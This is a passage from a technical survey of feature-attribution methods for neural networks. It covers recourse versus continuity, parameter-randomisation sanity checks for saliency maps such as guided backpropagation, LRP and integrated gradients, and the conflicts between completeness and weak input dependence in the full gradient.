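$$A(f, x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The scores must point from $x$ towards at least one satisfactory point. This definition is lenient because the scores may have any length, and a person with no options can receive any scores.

The theorem covers every utility that depends only on the outputs $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, provided that people aren't always satisfied already and that satisfying them is possible. The constraints must also allow movement along some line segment longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

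The idea of the proof needs only one feature and the model $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least $\tau = 1$ and can move by at most $\delta = 2$. Moving left by 2 raises the output by

$$(x - 2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x,$$

which is at least 1 if $x \le 3/4$. Moving right by 2 raises it by $4 + 4x$, which is at least 1 if $x \ge -3/4$. So a person below $-3/4$ has to go left and needs a negative score. A person above $3/4$ has to go right and needs a positive score. Between these points either direction works, but the score can't be zero, since a zero score points nowhere. A continuous score that is negative at one end and positive at the other must pass through zero somewhere in between, and there it fails a person who had two good options.

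For other utilities, Fokkema and colleagues use a model that is flat in the middle and rises or falls to a new level on both sides. People near the centre can reach the new level on either side, while people near the edges of the flat part can reach it only on the nearer side, so the same argument applies. In higher dimensions, Fokkema and colleagues place this model along the line segment.

The conflict disappears if people can't move as far. With $\delta = 1/2$ in the example, going left is enough only for $x \le -3/4$ and going right only for $x \ge 3/4$. Nobody in between has any options, so the score may pass through zero there, and $A(f, x) = x$ satisfies both requirements. For people who can change only one feature at a time, Fokkema and colleagues prove when both requirements can be satisfied. Roughly, it must be possible to assign a direction to everyone who has options so that groups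 with different directions never touch.

They illustrate the problem with a website that checks profile pictures. The model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and it accepts the picture if the result is at least 5,961, a difference of about 77 brightness levels. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG gave every pixel a score of zero, LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, and SHAP gave every pixel the same barely visible negative score. None of these maps helps to get the picture accepted, because brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't affect the contrast. Darkening only the background would have made the model accept it.

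How much the theorem counts against continuity depends on whether one reads scores as directions for changing the input. Fokkema and colleagues show that IG with baseline 0 fails people who want to lower the output of $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$. The score is $f(x) - 1$, which is about −0.63 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Read as advice, this means that both people should move left, which is the wrong way for someone far enough to the right. But a complete score is meant to measure the difference from the baseline output, not to give advice, and the output is 0.63 below the baseline for both people. The example is a good reason not to use IG for recourse, but it doesn't suggest that IG divides up the output wrongly.

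The conflict does arise for counterfactual explanations, which do give directions. They find the nearest input with a satisfactory outcome and report the difference. If the model accepts every point outside a circle, a person just right of the centre should go right and a person just left of it should go left, so the advice jumps at the centre. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the accepted inputs form a convex set, because the nearest accepted point is then unique and moves continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a single squared feature can break it. In the standard case of reaching a preferred class, the inputs with more than one nearest accepted point have zero volume, but everyone close to such an input has a neighbour who receives very different advice.

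Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity to keep recourse, which seems right when the purpose is to help a rejected applicant. They also suggest reporting all the directions that work instead of one, which avoids much of the harm. In the example with $\delta = 2$, the list is "left" below $-3/4$, "left or right" up to $3/4$, and "right" above that. The list still changes suddenly at two points, but two people who are nearly alike always share at least one option.

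## Dependence on the model's parameters

Parameter dependence requires that scores change with what the model has learned. It should exclude methods that don't use the model, such as a rule that gives every image the same fixed scores, which satisfies both input shift invariance and continuity. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training data, doesn't use the model either, but its output looks much more like an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with heatmaps for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it. A clean outline of a bird in a heatmap may therefore come from the photograph and not from anything the network has learned.

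### Three versions of the requirement

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases of a network and $f_\theta$ for the function it computes. "The scores depend on the parameters" can mean at least three things:

- *Weight version:* the scores change whenever any entry of $\theta$ changes.
- *Function version:* the scores change whenever $f_\theta$ changes.
- *Randomisation version:* on typical inputs, the scores change substantially when random numbers replace the learned values in $\theta$.

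The weight version contradicts implementation invariance. For any $c > 0$,

$$\frac{\max(0,\; c\,w^\top x)}{c} = \max(0,\; w^\top x),$$

so the weights on the two sides differ and the function does not. The two-feature model $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has first-layer weights $(2, 1)$, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1. With $c = 10$ these become $(20, 10)$, −10 and 0.1. Every parameter has changed, but the output at $(1, 1)$ is still $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the gradient is still $0.1 \times (20, 10) = (2, 1)$. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for the two networks and the weight version requires different ones, so no method can satisfy both. The weight version is the one to give up, because someone who asks about a prediction has no interest in a change that no input could reveal.

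The function version is also too strong. Capping the two-feature model's output at 100 changes the function, but not anywhere near the inputs between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The gradient, IG and the Shapley value therefore keep their scores at $(1, 1)$, as they should. Completeness implies a weaker condition, that if new parameters change $f(x) - f(x')$, at least one score must change, because the scores sum to that difference. IG and the Shapley value therefore meet this condition. So does the rule that gives the whole difference to the top-left pixel, although its heatmap, once scaled to a fixed range of brightness, shows the same single pixel for every model.

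Of the three versions, researchers test the one based on randomisation. It is less exact than the others because the tester must choose a source of random weights, a similarity measure and a threshold for how much change is enough.

### How the randomisation tests work

The main test of Adebayo and colleagues is cascading randomisation, which destroys the network from the top down:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image on the trained network.
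2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap of the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Randomising the weights of Inception v3, a large vision network, took 17 stages. The random weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. A second test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each layer.

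In the third test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its training set and can only guess the labels of new images. If a method gives similar heatmaps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, the heatmaps can't reflect the relation between images and labels.

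Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between heatmaps in four ways. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two heatmaps by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the heatmaps. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

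### Which heatmaps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up, passed the parameter randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which had passed the constant-shift test, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. On a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable heatmaps with trained weights and with completely random ones.

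In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the cascading test on more methods that change the rules of the backward pass. One group kept an SSIM close to 1 even after random weights had reached the convolutional layers, while the heatmaps of the other group changed.

| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
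| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, more disconnected |
| Gradient times input; IG | signed rank correlation near 0, absolute one still high | signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | changes, but most of the digit stays positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change | – |
| LRP with positive contributions only | SSIM close to 1 | – |
| PatternNet; PatternAttribution | SSIM close to 1 | – |
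| DeepLIFT | changes | – |

PatternAttribution was the only method in the 2017 shift experiment whose heatmap stayed the same when the input was shifted by a checkerboard or cat image. It performs so poorly on parameter dependence that this requirement and shift invariance clearly measure different things.

Guided backpropagation responds to the parameters of a network's early layers, but hardly at all to those of the later layers, where the network distinguishes between classes. Adebayo and colleagues reported no change however much of the network they randomised, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the heatmaps identical when the early layers became random.

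### Integrated gradients, signs and black pixels

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) criticized IG more strongly. They reported that random and trained networks produce explanations that are similar both visually and quantitatively. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the explanations, and that a network's architecture largely determines those features before training.

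Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a short reply to the workshop paper, traced the result for IG on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had taken absolute values of the scores, and it had counted the black pixels. With a black baseline, every black pixel has a score of exactly zero on every network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. These shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation. If a share $p$ of the pixels has a score of zero in both heatmaps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation in a large image is about

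$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same thing by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half are black.

When they kept the signs, the correlation between IG scores on the trained and the random network fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values and counted only non-black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining correlation arises because IG multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores on any network. Multiplying digit images by pure noise and comparing the results gave an average correlation of 0.424, so the random network's scores resembled the original ones no more than noise multiplied by the image would. Adebayo and colleagues missed this in their calibration because they compared IG heatmaps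 with plain noise, not with noise multiplied by the image.

As the network became random, its output for the original class dropped, so by completeness the sum of the IG scores also dropped towards zero. A heatmap doesn't show this drop because the software scales every set of scores to the same brightness range.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both kinds of correlation, so the two sides now agree on the numbers but interpret them differently. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a random network's heatmap for a legitimate explanation, since the bird or the digit is still visible. Sundararajan and Taly accept that heatmaps need more careful design, and they say they haven't shown IG to be trustworthy. The signed result is the fairer test of IG as a method, because the scores add up to the change in output only if they keep their signs. However, a heatmap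 of absolute values mostly shows the input image.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, point out that Adebayo and colleagues never say whether IG passed. For the single-layer test, they propose counting two heatmaps as different if their SSIM is below 0.99, a limit they take from research on how people perceive image quality. They define a method's overall sensitivity as the average of $1 - \text{SSIM}$ over all layers and images, and the method passes if this average is at least 0.01. This threshold is very lenient. In a network with ten layers, a method would pass even if randomizing nine of them had no effect on its heatmap, as long as randomizing the tenth lowered the SSIM to 0.9.

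### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that guided backpropagation on a random convolutional network approximately returns the input image. Take a network with one convolutional layer. Each filter $w_i$ looks at each small patch $y_j$ of the image, and the score of a class is

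$$f(x) = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i^\top y_j),$$

where the $V_{ij}$ are the output weights. The gradient for patch $j$ is the sum of $V_{ij}\,w_i$ over the active filters, those with $w_i^\top y_j > 0$. Guided backpropagation computes the same sum but leaves out every term with a negative $V_{ij}$.

If the filters are random, the active ones all point partly in the direction of the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average, leaving a component in the patch's direction. In the gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel this component and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the component adds up, and fitting the patches back together gives roughly the original picture. Any set of positive weights has this effect, so the class makes no difference.

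An extreme case with patches of two pixels makes this concrete. Take the four filters $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and use each of them twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. The two copies cancel, so the network's output is 0 for every input. For the patch $(1, 0)$ the active filters are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The gradient is

$$(1,1) + (1,-1) - (1,1) - (1,-1) = (0, 0),$$

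which is right for a function that is always zero. Guided backpropagation drops the negative copies and returns $(1,1) + (1,-1) = (2, 0)$. For the patch $(0, 1)$ it returns $(0, 2)$. It has copied the patch both times from a network that computes nothing, and it has also broken sensitivity (b), which requires a score of zero for any feature without influence. With only four filters the copy is coarse, and $(3, 1)$ also gives $(2, 0)$. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1 when each filter covers three by three pixels in three colours.

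Guided backpropagation needs small filters to produce a recognisable picture from a random network. On a photograph of a cat, it produced one from a random network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. On a smaller version of the photograph, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

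In a trained network the recovery is partial. The early filters have learned to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, leaving a clean picture. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG16 by randomising single layers. A random first layer made the guided backpropagation heatmap blurry, and a random middle layer made much of the background reappear. Randomising the fully connected layers while keeping the trained convolutional layers hardly changed the heatmap. They also made invisible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same.

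The theorem assumes normally distributed weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches similar results under milder assumptions that allow other weight distributions, and extends them to LRP.

### Products of non-negative matrices

LRP with positive contributions only fails for a different reason. It is the deep Taylor rule that Montavon and colleagues recommended for its continuity, in which each unit passes relevance down only along positive contributions. One can write the sharing in each layer as a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and the scores are then

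$$A = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r,$$

where $r$ is the relevance at the output and $Z_1$ belongs to the layer next to the input.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of factors grows. The matrices must settle down to a limit, and the limit must not contain a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. A matrix of rank one has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, so whatever vector $v$ arrives from above, the result is

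$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c,$$

a multiple of the same vector $c$. The later layers can then change only the overall size or sign of the scores, and scaling the heatmap removes the size.

Suppose that every layer has two units and shares relevance by the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first column, unit 1 passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first output, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second.

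| Number of layers | Scores for class A | Scores for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes' explanations to 30% of its previous size. The explanations give their highest scores to different features after one layer but are practically the same after five. Randomising the top layer of the five barely changes the result, because the four layers below turn any mixture of relevance on the two units into a first score between 0.567 and 0.575.

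The columns of $Z$ span a cone. Multiplying $Z$ by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each layer until only one direction is left.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Changing the 0.4 in the matrix to −0.4 gives, after three layers, about $(0.10, 0.35)$ for class A and $(-0.46, -0.01)$ for class B, which point in quite different directions. But negative entries don't always prevent convergence. A common version of LRP counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once, and Sixt and colleagues found that its heatmaps still converge. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. The epsilon rule of LRP equals gradient times input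 on ReLU networks, so it does not converge, and it is wrong to say that all versions of LRP fail.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so how close they come to rank one has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, passed both down and measured the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Using 200 images and five random vectors for each, they found a cosine of at least 0.99 for all the modified methods they analysed except the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT. Convergence was a little weaker for a version of LRP with very large weights on both signs. In a network of only six layers, the median cosine for LRP with positive contributions was within a millionth of 1.

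They also compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class on the same trained network, a test that doesn't require a randomised network. The converging methods produced almost identical heatmaps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods had values between 0.4 and 0.8. If a method gives the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", that heatmap can't show why the network chose one over the other.

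People may have overlooked the problem because most pictures in the standard datasets show a single object, and a heatmap of that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. The problem may not matter much in some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where low-level features already predict the disease and the image contains no evidence for a competing diagnosis.

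### When similar heatmaps are correct

Two heatmaps can also be similar because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. A random network may well respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct heatmap would then highlight the digit for both the random network and the trained one.

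They put this in terms of causal inference. The task influences the trained model, because the model learns from it, and it also influences the images on which one tests the method. It therefore confounds the effect of the model on the heatmap. To remove the confounding, one has to compare trained and random models within each task and then average:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

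Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random model.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, each image contained a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or a circle. One network had to identify the digit and another the added shape, if any, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each image consisted of two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and produced different heatmaps for the random ones. Both methods pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

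These experiments show that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges, but they don't refute Nie and colleagues. A network that learns to find rectangles will have different filters in its early layers from one that reads digits, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers. Two classes on the same network share the early layers, and their guided backpropagation heatmaps are almost identical. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is also visual, consisting of a handful of example heatmaps.

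Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising a network from the top layers down. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers, which the test leaves unchanged, and $g$ contains the upper layers, which it randomises. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method must then give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, so the two heatmaps ought to be partly alike. In their experiment on VGG16, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant in the LRP heatmaps regardless of how the upper layers were randomised.

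The two-feature model is an extreme case. It has a single hidden unit, so if randomisation changes its output weight from 1 to 0.3, the function is only multiplied by 0.3. The gradient goes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.6, 0.3)$, and the two heatmaps are identical after scaling. This is the correct result, because the new model still weights the first feature twice as heavily as the second.

Randomising one layer may barely change a network's function if the network has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after were still clearly correlated. If the function has barely changed, a large change in the heatmap would be an error. Sriram and Conati call a method sensitive for a single image only if its heatmap changes for every randomised layer,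 so their definition would penalise a method for correctly keeping its heatmap stable.

Several of these critics have a stake in the outcome, since Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek were among the inventors of LRP. Their argument is sound, but it explains only why irrelevant pixels stay irrelevant, not why the heatmaps for two different classes on one trained network should agree almost perfectly when other methods find clear differences. Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and IG in a test that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and measures how the output changes. That result may be compatible with the similarity between class heatmaps, because a method that finds the main object in an image will do well when the image contains only one object.

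### Noise passes the test

The other objection of Binder and colleagues concerns the measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two heatmaps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which leaves only $C_2$ in the numerator and makes the SSIM almost zero. Among heatmaps with fixed means and no negative covariance, Binder and colleagues prove that zero covariance gives the lowest expected value. The most uninformative heatmap therefore gets the best result. Gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, and this probably accounts for part of their good performance in the test. One cannot tell from a low SSIM how much of it comes from the random weights and how much from noise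 that was there all along.

A useless method can pass every version of the test. For example, a method could run the model on a thousand fixed images, seed a random number generator with the outputs, and return the resulting noise as the heatmap. The noise contains no information about which pixels mattered, but it changes completely whenever those outputs change, whether from random weights or shuffled labels. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the model's outputs.

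Passing is thus at most a necessary condition, but some later work treats it as more than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to HiT, a vision transformer designed to produce its own heatmaps of image patches. The heatmaps changed strongly, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result supports only the claim that the heatmaps depend on the weights. The earlier experiments on weights all used convolutional or fully connected networks, and this one tested only HiT's built-in heatmaps, so it doesn't settle how IG or LRP would behave on an ordinary transformer.

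Comparing a trained network with a ruined one is an easy test, because hardly anybody needs an explanation of a ruined network. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares good models with each other. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways. The paper checks whether the scores match each model's actual sensitivity to its features, and whether differences in scores between models match differences in sensitivity. The seeded noise would presumably fail, since its scores have no relation to how the model responds. LIME gave notably more uniform explanations across the set than SHAP did, but uniformity alone doesn't show whether LIME picks up what the good models have in common or misses real differences between them.

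## Requirements that clash with completeness

Continuity conflicts with advice on recourse, and completeness has conflicts of its own. The clearest one concerns ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Their input space divides into regions, and in region $U_i$ the network computes

$$f(x) = w_i^\top x + b_i,$$

with the same weights $w_i$ and the same constant $b_i$ throughout. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, propose a requirement for such models that they call weak dependence on inputs. Within a region, the scores may depend on $w_i$ and $b_i$, but not on where in the region $x$ lies.

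People usually explain a linear model by its weights, which are the same for every input. Weak dependence extends this practice to piecewise linear models. If two loan applicants fall in the same region, an extra dollar of income has the same effect on both, so scores that measure such effects should agree. The gradient satisfies the requirement because it equals $w_i$. Srinivas and Fleuret also list guided backpropagation as satisfying it, but guided backpropagation meets only half of the definition. It is constant within a region, but it can differ between two networks with the same $w_i$ and $b_i$.

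No method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness with a fixed baseline $x'$, unless the model is flat in every region. Weak dependence gives any two inputs $x$ and $y$ in the same region the same scores, and therefore the same sum. Completeness requires the sums $f(x) - f(x')$ and $f(y) - f(x')$, which differ by $w_i^\top(x - y)$. This difference is nonzero for some pairs of inputs unless the model is flat in that region. In the two-feature model $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ lie in the same region and have outputs of 2 and 4. With a zero baseline, completeness requires their scores to sum to 2 and 4 respectively, but weak dependence requires both inputs to have the same scores.

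Input shift invariance and weak dependence don't imply each other, although Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence. IG with a baseline that moves with the data is shift invariant but not weakly dependent. The scores $b_i w_i$ are weakly dependent, since they depend only on the region's linear function, but they aren't shift invariant, because a shift by $m$ changes $b_i$ to $b_i - w_i^\top m$.

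They use IG to argue that completeness has a price. Their example has slopes of 1 and 3 when both features are at most 1, and slopes of 3 and 1 when both are larger. A continuous model with these two pieces is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

(Their version drops to zero when only one feature exceeds 1, but IG gives the same scores at the points below.)

| Input | Gradient | IG, zero baseline |
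|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, yet IG's ranking of the two features changes. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. But the continuous model is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, so each feature's contribution is clear. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1.5 adds 3.5 whatever the value of $x_1$, and raising $x_1$ by the same amount adds 2.5. The Shapley value gives the same scores as IG. As in the investment example, the IG ranking correctly reflects how much each feature contributed to the total, but it is wrong about which feature would affect the output more if each changed slightly.

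### A wider definition of completeness

One might reply that the scores need not add up to the output, as long as someone who has both the scores and the input can work the output out. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore call a set of scores $S(x)$ complete if there is a single function $\phi$ with

$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$$

for every model and every input. A second version recovers $f(x) - f(x')$ from the scores at both points and the points themselves. Ordinary completeness is the case in which $\phi$ just adds up the scores.

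A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$, so multiplying each component of the gradient by the corresponding input and summing the products gives the output. On such networks, the gradient therefore satisfies both weak dependence and the wider form of completeness.

With biases the conflict returns, because a linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters and there are only $d$ scores. The proof has three steps:

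1. By weak dependence, the scores in region $U_i$ are a function of $w_i$ and $b_i$, which turns $d + 1$ numbers into $d$.
2. Two different linear functions, with parameters $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$, must therefore share the same scores.
3. Given those scores and an input $x$ from the region, $\phi$ would have to return both $w^\top x + b$ and $w'^\top x + b'$. Two linear functions that agree throughout an open region are identical, which contradicts step 2.

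A baseline doesn't generally help. The models $\max(0, x - 1)$ and $\max(0, x - 2)$ both have slope 0 at the baseline 0 and slope 1 at the input 3. But the first rises by 2 between these points and the second by 1, so the slopes can't determine the rise. Srinivas and Fleuret note exceptions for networks without biases and for cases where the input and baseline lie in the same linear piece.

Step 2 holds if the scores vary continuously with the parameters, but the paper doesn't state this assumption. Without it, the single score 0.2753 could encode both a weight of 0.25 and a constant of 0.73 by alternating their digits, and $\phi$ could recover both numbers. Nobody could use such a score as an explanation, so the flaw is more in the definition than in the conclusion.

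### Giving scores to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by giving scores to the biases as well as the features. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b.$$

The derivation of this starts with a network without biases. Multiplying its input by $k > 0$ multiplies the output by $k$, and differentiating $f(kx) = k f(x)$ with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives $\nabla f(x)^\top x = f(x)$. A bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the same argument gives the formula for a network with biases.

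The full gradient consists of the input gradient and, for each bias, the derivative of the output with respect to that bias, multiplied by the bias. In the two-feature model, it is $(2, 1)$ for the features and $-1$ for the bias at both $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. These three numbers fully describe the linear function, so they can be used to calculate its output at each point, $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$.

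The full gradient does not restrict credit to features. On $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it credits the whole output of 1 to the leading constant and nothing to $x$. Srinivas and Fleuret consider crediting constants an advantage because the method then needs no baseline. But $x$ still receives zero attribution, as it does under the plain gradient, and this violates sensitivity (a).

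The full gradient also violates implementation invariance. Adding a hidden unit that outputs 1 for every input and subtracting 1 at the output leaves the function unchanged, but gives the full gradient two new entries, 1 and −1.

To display all this in one picture, Srinivas and Fleuret define FullGrad, a heatmap for convolutional networks. They take the absolute values of gradient times input and of the bias terms of each convolutional filter, rescale each map to between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps up. They leave out the biases of fully connected layers because these have no position in the image.

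Srinivas and Fleuret concede that FullGrad, like any heatmap, can't satisfy both completeness and weak dependence on the input. The form they recommend satisfies neither. It violates weak dependence because gradient times input varies within a linear region, and it violates completeness because doubling the model's output leaves the rescaled heatmap unchanged. They mention that dropping the multiplication by the input can restore weak dependence, and that dropping the absolute values and rescaling can restore completeness.

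Their case for FullGrad therefore rests on experiments. Using a VGG16 network and ImageNet photographs, they blackened the lowest-scoring pixels and measured how much the output changed. It changed less with FullGrad than with the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG or Grad-CAM. They used the lowest-scoring pixels because removing the highest-scoring ones had not distinguished several methods from random removal, since black pixels disturb the network wherever they are. On CIFAR-100, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the classifier, and accuracy fell most with FullGrad.

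Another test involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. FullGrad did badly when it took absolute values and better when it didn't, but leaving them out worsened its results on the first two tests. These results support the full gradient as a source of information, but they don't show that one way of turning it into a heatmap is best.

### Three contradictions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive three contradictions by changing the 2017 axioms slightly. They use "sensitivity" to mean only part (b), the rule that a feature without influence scores zero.

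*Completeness without a baseline* requires the scores to add up to $f(x)$ itself. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature has any influence, so by sensitivity (b) every score is zero and the scores cannot add up to 5. This is the simplest case of the bias problem, since a constant belongs to no feature. A baseline solves it by subtracting the constant, and the full gradient does so by crediting the constant to a bias. Excluding constants from the model also works, because gradient times input satisfies both requirements on ReLU networks without biases.

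*Local sensitivity* requires a feature's score to be zero if the feature has no influence within a distance $\delta$ of the input, even if it matters elsewhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a two-feature model that returns 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, with a baseline at which both features are negative. At an input with $x_1$ larger than $\delta$, no change within the distance $\delta$ affects the output, so local sensitivity requires both scores to be zero, but completeness requires them to add up to 1.

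The conflict doesn't depend on the jump in that model. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is constant near $x = 2$, so local sensitivity with $\delta = 1/2$ requires a score of zero there, while completeness with baseline 0 requires a score of 1. Sensitivity (a) also requires a nonzero score there, so local sensitivity contradicts the 2017 list even without completeness.

*Strong symmetry* requires two interchangeable features to receive equal scores at every input, even when their values differ. Suppose a model counts how many of its two features are at least 0, and the baseline is $(-2, -2)$. The count is the sum of two functions, each depending on one feature. By completeness and sensitivity (b), each function's whole change goes to its own feature. By linearity, these scores add, giving $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, -1)$, but strong symmetry and completeness require $(1/2, 1/2)$.

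Strong symmetry is a poor requirement anyway. For $x_1 + x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, it would split the total evenly, although one feature contributed three times as much as the other. Taimeskhanov and Garreau introduced it as a more natural formulation than the 2017 axiom. A better way to strengthen that axiom is to require the scores to swap when the two input values swap. This requirement is compatible with the other axioms if the baseline is the same for both features, and the Shapley value satisfies all of them together.

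Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from these results that adding, strengthening or weakening an axiom "seems to inevitably undermine" the system. This goes too far, because IG and the Shapley value satisfy the whole 2017 list and also affine scale invariance, which is not on it. Sarpong and Commey write that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to retain. That is true of requirements that conflict, such as completeness and weak dependence, but a method can satisfy all the 2017 axioms at once.

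### Methods that must stay close to gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also object that the axioms make methods too similar. Their theorem adds continuity in the model, which keeps the input fixed and limits how much the scores change when the model changes:

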